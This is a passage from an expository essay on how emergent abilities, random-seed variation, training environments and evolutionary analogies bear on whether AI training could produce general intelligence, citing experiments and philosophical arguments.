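Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like a sudden jump in the task score, because errors compound, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 80% of steps right completes the task about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). At 90% per step it succeeds 12%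 of the time, and at 95%, 36% of the time.

They tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models of different sizes add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, instead of marking it right or wrong, scores improved steadily with model size. They also asked many more questions and found that even the smallest models got a few answers exactly right. A short test would have missed this, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

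Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also chose scoring methods that produced apparent jumps in ability in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, in six of their examples, small models were giving the right answers more probability well before their scores improved. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose between options and partial credit makes little sense.

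Schaeffer and colleagues' reply shows convincingly that researchers could have predicted the improvement in arithmetic with a better measure. The improvement is no less useful for that, since someone who needs a correct sum gets little benefit from an answer with most of its digits right.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which smoother measures made results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target computation. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some jumps remain when the measure changes. In its experiments, the probability that models gave to the right answers on MMLU and a similar Chinese test stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level.

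For most of this evidence, researchers trained only one model of each size, so they couldn't tell whether a larger model had gained an ability because of its size or by luck.

### Training the same network hundreds of times

Training involves many random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of its data. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so researchers can change the seed and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this up to 250 times for each size of network. They used four tasks:

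| Task | Seeds per setup | What the network had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 250 | Count through sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 |
| Addition | 200 | Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits |
| MMLU | 80 in the main experiments | Relearn to answer the questions after losing part of its weights |
| Forming questions | 80 | Turn unfamiliar kinds of statement into questions |

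In the addition task, the networks wrote their answers backwards and had markers showing which digits belonged together. At many sizes, runs either did well on the longer numbers or mostly failed, with few in between.

As the networks grew, the share of runs in the successful cluster rose gradually, apart from a sharper change when networks went from two layers to three. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, so someone who trained one network of each size would probably have seen a jump.

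Suppose the chance of success rises smoothly with model size, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% across four sizes. A researcher who tests one model at each size might get failure, failure, success, success, and conclude that the ability needs the third size. Another researcher running the same experiment might get failure, success, failure, success, and conclude that the results make no sense.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each network by its error on the worst digit of each answer, a measure that changes smoothly, and still found clusters. All-or-nothing scoring therefore didn't cause the clusters, and Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover these cases. Wei and colleagues' account also needs correcting, because an ability can become possible at a network size well below the one at which it usually appears.

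Chance seems to affect the outcome only once a network is big enough to represent the solution. One-layer networks could count almost perfectly at the lengths in their training data, but every one failed at length 60, regardless of width or seed.

In the counting task, making the networks wider first lowered the chance that a run would succeed, then raised it. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so average performance fell at first only because fewer runs succeeded.

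#### Two rules that fit the same examples

In the question-forming task, success can depend on which of two rules a network learns. The networks learned from pairs such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" and "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" This example fits both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and the correct English rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause.

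The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" No question in the training data distinguished between the rules, though other sentences that the networks only had to copy could bias them towards one rule.

In one version of the experiment, networks with three layers mostly scored about 70%, which means they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time. Marcus's copying networks also learned a rule that fit every training example, but the gap in their training data made failure nearly certain. In this experiment, both rules fit the training data, and the random seed determined which one a network learned.

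#### A larger language model

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with versions of the open model Qwen2.5. They randomized the weights in two of each model's last components, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the version with half a billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored that well when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

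This is weaker evidence about intelligence than it may seem. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the lower cluster consisted mainly of models that didn't reply in the required format, and learning to answer with one of four letters is a modest ability. The experiment is more informative about how chance and data interact, since more of the right data made an unreliable outcome reliable.

### What changes inside the network

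A curve alone can't show whether a network has formed a new internal mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes new mechanisms from jumps caused by scoring and from changes that occur at a critical model size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used copies saved throughout training, from ten random seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

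In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should write 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability a model gave the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

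At the same moment, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention fairly evenly over the text. One began attending to the previous token, and another to the place in the earlier sequence to copy from.

To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the network saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after the jump, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the older copy could already do nearly everything except find the right information.

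Each of these tests used a single prompt, and other prompts for the same task became solvable at other times. A model may therefore acquire what looks like one ability in several pieces. Baherwani and colleagues point out that the models were small and the tasks simple.

They then trained small transformers on an artificial puzzle whose solution they knew. For each part of the answer, the network had to work out whether a different selection from 16 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. When every selection contained eight digits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits, it solved the puzzle in under 1,000 steps. The calculation was easy, and nearly all the difficulty was in finding which digits to use.

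Larger networks may be more likely to learn an ability because they usually have more attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is another chance of finding the right pattern. Adding heads helped on both of their artificial tasks, but adding layers made the odd-or-even puzzle harder to learn, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### How much do larger models vary?

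The two clusters might be peculiar to small networks and carefully chosen tasks. For broad tests of ability, the evidence is mixed.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained most of the models that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. They found that average scores were very similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Yet models with similar average scores often answered individual questions differently. Agreement between runs of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

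Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different random seeds assigned to each possible next token. The models' predictions first became more alike as they all learned which words are common, then grew apart as they began to use context. The predictions of larger models slowly converged again, while those of the smallest never did. Models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start, which suggests that chance matters most where there is little data.

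The results for models with more than a billion parameters point in different directions:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. They still varied when the data came in the same order and only the starting weights changed.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. A change to the early training raised each of them by nearly two points, so the benefit was the same whatever the seed.
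- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three attempts to train a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. All three always reasoned in Greek, but their accuracy differed by more than any change of data or method had produced.

Some mechanisms form very predictably. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads appeared at almost the same training step with three different random seeds, and a simple formula based on the amount and length of text in each step predicted when they would appear.

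Training seems to reliably produce abilities that ordinary text exercises constantly, while chance has more influence on abilities that the data barely require. An average over many tests can hide this, because a model that happens to do well on one ability may do poorly on another. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in their Qwen models, whose overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster even when their MMLU results split into two. Scaling laws for loss therefore can't show which runs will gain an ability that the data barely require. Nobody has published an experiment that trained a frontier model hundreds of times, so the role of chance at that scale is unknown.

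### Rare but replicable emergence

These experiments suggest one way large-scale training could produce something that most attempts miss. Rare but replicable emergence means that few training runs or setups produce an outcome, but people can reproduce it once they know a working recipe.

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a rare outcome, the number of attempts makes an enormous difference:

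| Chance of success per run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 88% |

A team that tries a method three times and fails each time might wrongly conclude that the method can't work. A method with a success rate of 2% would fail all three times 94% of the time. Even 100 failures in a row would not rule out a success rate of up to about 3%, because a method with that rate would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

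Making the network bigger could work as well as training it more times. If the extra size raises a run's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.5, three large runs are about as likely to succeed at least once as 100 small ones. The larger network is then worth using if each run takes less compute than about 34 small ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but in the addition experiment, too, most runs failed at small sizes and most succeeded at larger ones.

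One successful training run can be enough, because a trained network is a file of numbers that its developers can copy exactly. Each copy has the ability, however unlikely it was to emerge. The developers can run thousands of copies at once and use the network as the starting point for further training.

The developers have to recognise the successful run. If they train 100 networks and pick the one with the highest score, it may only have made lucky guesses, so they need to test it again on new questions.

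Retraining a network is a less reliable way to reproduce it than copying it. Repeating a run with the same seed should in principle give the same network, but differences in how computers order their calculations can prevent this in large runs. With a new seed, the chance of success is still only 0.02. To succeed routinely, researchers have to find out what the lucky run got right and change the training recipe. Baherwani and colleagues did this for their odd-or-even puzzle by directing the network's attention, and Zhao and colleagues did it for the MMLU format by adding more MMLU questions.

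Something like this may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. After one company achieved a near-perfect score, others did the same within weeks. This suggests that the outcome was no longer rare. However, the companies have not published their methods and probably learned from one another, so their successes are not independent.

#### When more attempts don't help

The formula assumes that every run has some chance of success. If p is zero, no number of runs will help, as with the one-layer networks that could not count beyond their training. Runs that share an architecture and a dataset also share their flaws. A hundred new seeds would not help a network whose training data lack the necessary information, so it may be better to change the architecture or the data than the seed.

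For general intelligence, nobody knows p, or even whether it was above zero with the methods available in a given year. The formula shows that a long series of failures is compatible with eventual success, but it gives no reason to expect success.

Predicting general intelligence from results on small abilities is an extrapolation. The experiments with many seeds involved tasks such as adding long numbers or repeating a sequence, whereas general intelligence covers many abilities, including the ability to learn new ones. If it required ten independent chance events, each with a probability of one half, only about one run in a thousand would have all ten. If greater scale raised each probability to 0.99, about 90% of runs would. The forecast depends almost entirely on how many such events are required and how quickly their probabilities rise with scale.

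The breaks are also unlikely to be independent. The attention pattern that lets a network copy a number could help it reuse a name or follow an example, so a run that gains one ability may gain others with it. Complete success and complete failure would then both be more common than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also applies to the label "AGI". Someone who calls a system AGI only once it can do every task on a long list is using an all-or-nothing score. A system could improve steadily on all the tasks and still seem to become AGI suddenly.

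### Is a collection of abilities intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, argue that no number of emergent abilities would amount to emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator has many abilities, but it can't recognize that two problems are alike or adapt one of its methods to a new purpose. In their view, an intelligent system solves a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas that it can easily modify, which they call doing "more with less". For example, physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge, light and sound.

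They also think AI researchers use the word "emergence" too loosely. A fluid has emergent properties because physicists can predict its behaviour from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule. A sudden jump in a test score isn't evidence of anything similar inside a network. They argue that to show emergence, researchers would have to find simpler internal variables that explain what the network does.

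By this standard, the best evidence comes from studies of networks' internal workings. The variables that Yang and colleagues found in Llama are a small example, because the same mechanism completes an ABA pattern whatever the words are. Baherwani and colleagues provide another, in which a few attention patterns explain most of a sudden improvement. But both examples involve simple tasks, and a compact mechanism for repeating a sequence falls far short of the inverse square law.

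Krakauer and colleagues add that a person can often grasp a new task in minutes from a spoken explanation, while a monkey needs long training. They say nobody has shown this kind of change in an LLM. LLMs follow new instructions without changes to their weights. This behaviour looks similar, but it doesn't show that the instruction has reorganised how they represent the task.

#### Human experts as a patchwork

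The philosopher Daniel Kilov replied in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that most human thinking would fail this test as well. He starts with a well-known 1980 experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue if they were strong enough to kill the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 out of 15 found the solution without being told the story was relevant, while most did in versions with a hint.

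Experts are often no better at applying what they know to something slightly different. Kilov cites studies in which:

- experienced surgeons had little advantage on a surgical simulator they had not used before
- radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture
- chess experts lost most of their superior memory for positions when the pieces were placed at random
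- expert bridge players found it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.

Kilov concludes that expertise consists mainly of a huge number of specialised patterns, or "more with more". It looks flexible because an expert has already met so many variations. If we still call experts intelligent, then a machine made of millions of narrow specialists, which Kilov calls an "archipelago of experts", should count as a general intelligence too.

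The reply counters the claim that intelligence must rest on a few unifying ideas. Kilov accepts that people sometimes find such ideas, like the inverse square law, but these discoveries are rare, and most people never make one. A definition of AGI based on the range of tasks a human can do shouldn't require them.

But Kilov's evidence is mostly about whether people can transfer a skill they already have, and general intelligence also includes learning new skills. A neurologist may be bad at diagnosing heart disease but could retrain as a cardiologist. A fixed collection of specialists, however large, could not add a new one for a task that none of them had trained for. An archipelago of specialists would therefore need some general way to add new ones, and Kilov's reply does not answer this part of Krakauer and colleagues' demand.

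That makes learning a better test than the number of abilities. As under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, whether Astra's quick grasp of unfamiliar games counts as "more with less" depends on whether the "less" includes its training.

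## How rare are the conditions that produce general intelligence?

Whether a training run produces general intelligence depends partly on what the network has to learn. A network that only plays chess may never need to understand anything else, no matter how large it is or how many random seeds its developers try.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described two views about training environments, the tasks or data a network learns from. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would lead a network to general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that few would, and that in most environments a network would get stuck with narrow skills.

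### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo asks how much better a generally intelligent system would score than a narrow one in a given environment, and whether a series of small improvements leads to the general system.

A loss landscape makes the difference clear. Each place in the landscape is one setting of the network's weights, and its height is the loss. Gradient descent walks downhill in small steps. Suppose the heights along one route are 10, 7, 4, 6, 3 and 1, with a narrow skill at 4 and general intelligence at 1. General intelligence scores much better, but a network that starts at 10 stops at 4, because the next step goes up to 6. If that 6 were a 3.5, the network would walk all the way down. (A real network has millions of directions to move in, so it may find a way around the hill.)

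An environment can fail to meet either condition. In noughts and crosses, a short list of moves is enough for perfect play, so general intelligence would give no advantage. The odd-or-even puzzle from the previous section had a perfect solution, but networks made almost no progress towards it until researchers directed the networks' attention.

Ngo argues for hard paths mainly from the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need general intelligence to play chess or Go well, but the programs they built to play these games well could do nothing else. Training can directly reward a network only for the tasks it is given, not for doing well on tasks unlike any of those.

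Language models have weakened this argument, since predicting text has produced much broader abilities than any game did. In 2020, Ngo thought it plausible that training on text alone would level off before models could reason well, and developers did later add reinforcement learning. But text is an unusual environment, because generally intelligent beings wrote it. An engineer needs only one good environment, but finding one is little evidence that most others would work.

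### Training on patterns instead of text

Two experiments tested environments that contain no human thought. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) used the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

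They trained a separate small transformer to predict the patterns from each of many rules. Then they froze most of each model's weights and trained the rest on visual puzzles and on predicting moves in expert chess games. Models that had learned from uniform or repeating patterns generally did worse than those that had learned from complex ones. Some chaotic patterns were bad preparation too, probably because they were too close to random. However, nearly all the models eventually mastered the puzzles, so the patterns mostly affected how fast they learned to solve them.

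In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on richer grid patterns. Each sequence followed a new random rule, which the model had to infer from the sequence itself. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, they trained the model on ordinary text, mathematics or code. It scored 4–6% better on a standard measure of prediction than a model without the first phase, and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with the patterns also helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text.

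The benefit for reasoning was modest. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The models still needed billions of tokens of human writing or code. These experiments are some evidence that many environments teach useful parts of intelligence, but they don't show that any of them leads to general intelligence.

### The argument from evolution

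General intelligence has arisen at least once without a designer. Several writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, have argued that if evolution could produce it, people probably can too. *10 quick takes about AGI* presents a recent version, in which the algorithms for reasoning can't be too hard to find, because evolution found them by mutation and fitted them into a brain that runs on about 10 watts. The argument appeals to supporters of brute-force training because evolution also produced intelligence without a theory of how thinking works. But as a reader of the post objected, evolution's success shows that the algorithms can be found, not that they are easy to find.

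Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine two versions of the argument. In one, computers get fast enough to repeat evolution. Their deliberately high estimate is that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total at any time. Simulating each neuron with a very simple model takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life. That makes 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations per second. With simpler and more detailed models, their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16.

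Engineers could save a lot of that computation, since they wouldn't need to evolve immune systems or keep trying mutations that are always lethal. Gradient descent also calculates a useful change to every weight, instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the total saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so they doubt that this version of the argument works.

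The other version is that a problem can't be extremely hard for engineers if a blind process like evolution solved it. Nobody would have to repeat evolution, but the argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

#### Why our own existence is poor evidence

The evolution of human-level intelligence on Earth may tell us nothing about how likely it was, because of an observation selection effect. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who considers the question will find that it evolved on their own planet, because there is nobody on the other planets to consider it.

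Ngo uses this point to defend the hard paths hypothesis. Human ancestors lived in large groups, cooked meat, had long childhoods and could handle objects with great precision. If general intelligence needed all of these at once, a designer might struggle to find the right environment, even though humans did evolve.

How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you find that you are in one of the first ten. There are two leading ways to work out the chance of heads:

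- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Someone picked this way is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads, and has a 1% chance after tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which makes its probability 100/101, or about 99%.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the effect of the room number, so the probability of heads is 50%.

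The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us. But this conclusion requires almost no biology, and the same assumption also implies that the world certainly contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. Relying on the assumption alone would be unwise.

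Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because all observers find that they evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Other facts about evolution can still be evidence.

### What evidence survives?

#### Clever animals

The selection effect guarantees that every necessary step happened in our own ancestry, but not that anything similar happened in other branches of life. So if a trait evolved independently in several branches, it probably wasn't extremely hard to evolve, at least from where those branches started.

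Octopuses can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, are also highly intelligent.

The evidence from birds has become stronger since 2012. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that birds and mammals probably evolved complex neural circuits independently. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots match chimpanzees on cognitive tests, although their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. Four brain features that seem important for complex thought, including a large number of neurons that combine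 information, also evolved separately.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these animals could still owe their intelligence to one lucky development in a shared ancestor, such as a nervous system like ours, which evolved only once. A crow's way of thinking also might not scale up to a human's, much as a chess program can't be extended to do science.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but that isn't strong evidence that the last step to it is hard, since the first species to take that step may fill the niche and drive its rivals to extinction. Ngo suggests imagining that an animal species had as many neurons as we do, without extra weight or energy use, and another hundred million years to evolve. Ngo expects that most species would get better at their own way of life but would never do advanced mathematics, for example because they are solitary or have no use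 for complex tools. This is a guess, but the evidence from clever animals can't rule it out.

#### The timing of evolution

Evolution took about four billion years to produce humans, and the Earth may remain habitable for only another billion or so. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. We have no prior reason to expect the time evolution typically needs to match the lifetime of a star. If it typically needed much less, we would probably have appeared earlier. If it typically needs vastly more, intelligent life would evolve on only a few lucky planets, and it would find, as we do, that it had evolved before its planet became uninhabitable.

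The economist Robin Hanson compares the evolution of intelligence to picking a series of locks by trial and error in one hour, when we hear only about the successes. Even if one of the locks would take a million years on average, successful attempts will have opened it in about 12 to 18 minutes. So we can't tell how hard an evolutionary step was from how long it took.

We can learn something about the number of hard steps, though. In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. If 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years were left when humans appeared, we used 80% of the time. The share of successful planets that would finish at least this early is then 0.8^n:

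| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. But a single step could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

Biologists now disagree about whether there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there were none, and that humans appeared fairly quickly once the Earth's surface had become suitable. If so, intelligence took so long to evolve because the planet had to become suitable first, and AI developers can skip that delay. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older model,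 partly on the grounds that rare intelligence would most simply explain why we see no sign of aliens.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. This seems reasonable for the step from simple nervous systems to clever animals, which evolved independently more than once. The evidence for the step from clever animals to people is much weaker. All the evidence, for both steps, concerns what evolution can do, and a training run may not be much like evolution.

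### Is training like evolution or like childhood?

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people compare evolution with the wrong part of AI development. A brain is itself a learning system, so what evolution found was a way of learning. Byrnes prefers this comparison:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the network |
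| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | Trained network |

Evolution isn't in the table because engineers take its place by writing the code. Byrnes expects this to continue. Automated search is good at producing programs that are quick to test but too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to test but works by fairly simple principles, like gradient descent.

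If Byrnes is right, evolution's success is no reason to expect a single training run to produce general intelligence. A child is a better precedent, developing general intelligence in under 20 years with a suitable learning algorithm. This is encouraging about how much computation is needed, because a childhood is far shorter than a billion years of evolution. But it leaves open whether gradient descent on a transformer is a suitable algorithm.

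Training an LLM seems to do some of what evolution did for humans and some of what learning in childhood does. Nobody wrote the attention heads that let Llama work out an ABA pattern from a few examples, so training produced at least some ways of learning by itself. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in a loose sense, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough, because a person working on a hard problem keeps building new knowledge and then uses it. The models that mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 make this doubt less convincing, because they built up knowledge of each game while they played, although they needed software to preserve their reasoning.

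#### Starting with language

Children also need a culture to learn from, and evolution took a long time to produce one. Byrnes describes the beginning of culture as a chicken-and-egg problem, because early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas unless others listened, and there was no benefit to listening until someone had ideas to share. AI developers avoid this problem because they can start with a huge body of human writing.

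This is a good reason to think that training could be easier than evolution, and it applies just where the evidence from other animals ends. However, an LLM's success wouldn't show that general intelligence develops easily from nothing, since the LLM's environment exists only because evolution had already produced people.

A network may need to be given more than language. Ngo points out that the flexible handling of objects is difficult to simulate. People have also written down far fewer scientific theories than sentences, and Ngo notes that a network might need thousands or millions of examples of theories before it could invent good new ones.

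### Evolving agents without a goal

Researchers at Harvard University's Kempner Institute have tried to find out what evolves when nobody provides human data or even a goal. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, filled simulated worlds with up to about 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small neural network. The institute presented the work to a wider audience in John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*

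The agents need water, energy and "biomass", the material for making new agents. They can move, eat, rest and reproduce, and in some experiments attack. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes to the weights. There is no score to maximise, but agents that are bad at finding resources leave fewer descendants.

In the main experiment, the world is a beach next to an ocean. At first, agents wander onto the land, can't find their way back to water and die there. Over time this moves most of the biomass onto the beach, and the population in the water shrinks. Any agent that can walk inland, eat and return then has a feast waiting for it. The researchers call such trips "mining", and counted a run as a success if the biomass lying on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each setup with four random seeds:

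| World size | Agents at the start | Successful runs with a compass | Successful runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The compass, which tells an agent which way it is facing, mattered most. In a larger set of 192 runs, it made mining emerge at about 35 times the rate, while enlarging the world from 128 × 128 to 512 × 512 raised the rate about sixfold. Small populations often died out before they could discover anything. Large ones survived longer and tried many more mutations at once, which gave them more chances of success, much like training with more random seeds. Mining emerged more reliably in bigger worlds, but the miners in the largest world removed only about 14% of the biomass on land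 in their first success, compared with about 82% in the smallest.

The shape of the land also affected whether agents learned to mine. With a compass, they learned in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west on an island always leads back to water, while no rule that simple works around a lake. In Ngo's terms, mining was worthwhile in both places, but the island had an easier path to it.

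In other experiments, agents that could see nearby squares moved less, ate more and attacked more accurately than blind ones.

These behaviours are very far from general intelligence. The networks have only 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory, so an agent can't recall where it found food a moment ago. It also can't learn during its lifetime, since only mutation changes its weights. Although nobody set a goal, people chose the resources, the senses and the possible actions, and a compass makes water much easier to find when it is always in the same direction.

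The experiment is evidence that conditions can make a behaviour that arose only by rare accident appear regularly. It can't show whether the same would happen with more advanced abilities. John quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the work, as saying "We don't know yet" about whether evolving a virtual octopus would require an enormous world or just a well-designed one.

### Hard to find and easy to repeat

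Nearly every child who inherits a human genome and grows up among people becomes generally intelligent, and this would be true even if that genome had evolved only through extraordinary luck. So conditions that rarely arise by chance are not necessarily hard to reproduce once they are known.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q before anyone knows what works, and with probability r when it follows a known recipe. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average, and each repeat takes 1/r. With q = 0.001 and r = 0.9, researchers would need an average of 1,000 attempts to find the recipe and about 1.1 to repeat the success.

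AI companies often reach similar abilities within months of one another, as they did at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and on ARC-AGI-3. They used different random seeds, code and engineers, so these abilities can't depend on a single lucky training run. This is good evidence that r is high for those abilities, although we rarely hear about failed runs.

It's much weaker evidence about q. The companies all use transformers, start with next-token prediction on much of the same text, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Dario Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. If the transformer was a lucky find, they all benefited from the same luck. Their results are a bit like intelligence in octopuses and crows, which evolved separately but from an ancestor that already had neurons.

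If a company reached similar abilities with a very different kind of network and very different data, that would be better evidence that many approaches work. The small networks that formed variables without attention hint at this, but only on a simple task. And if general intelligence requires something that current models lack, we can't infer from their similar test scores how easy it would be to find or repeat.

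Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found a related pattern in language models. They made small random changes to all of a trained model's weights and checked whether it got better at various tasks. Such changes rarely helped small models, but the share that helped rose steadily with model size. They also tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50, and had the resulting models vote on each answer. This mostly worked as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same training computation. The method relies on starting from a trained model, since nobody could produce a language model by guessing its weights from scratch.

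In this case, the hard part is reaching a well-trained network, and many improvements are then close by. Variety in the training data seems important for this. When Gan and Isola trained a small network on many kinds of curve, random changes to the network produced many different continuations of a new curve, including good ones. Without that training, the changes had almost no useful effect.

However, guessing has limits. Some of the language models' gains came from formatting answers correctly, not from better reasoning. Most of the successful changes also produced specialists, so a model that improved at mathematics might get worse at chemistry.

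## How much human guidance does training get?

Minimally guided training would give a general network little more than a learning rule, raw data and a simple objective. Today's models get far more guidance, and AI companies spend large sums providing it.

### What people supply

DeepSeek has published much of its recipe for R1, one of the best reasoning models when it came out in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list what went into it:

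| Ingredient | What DeepSeek used |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Text | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, after filtering |
| Example answers | About 800,000, three quarters of them showing reasoning |
| Ratings | 66,000 pairs of answers with a preferred one, and 106,000 prompts whose answers carried the label "safe" or "unsafe" |
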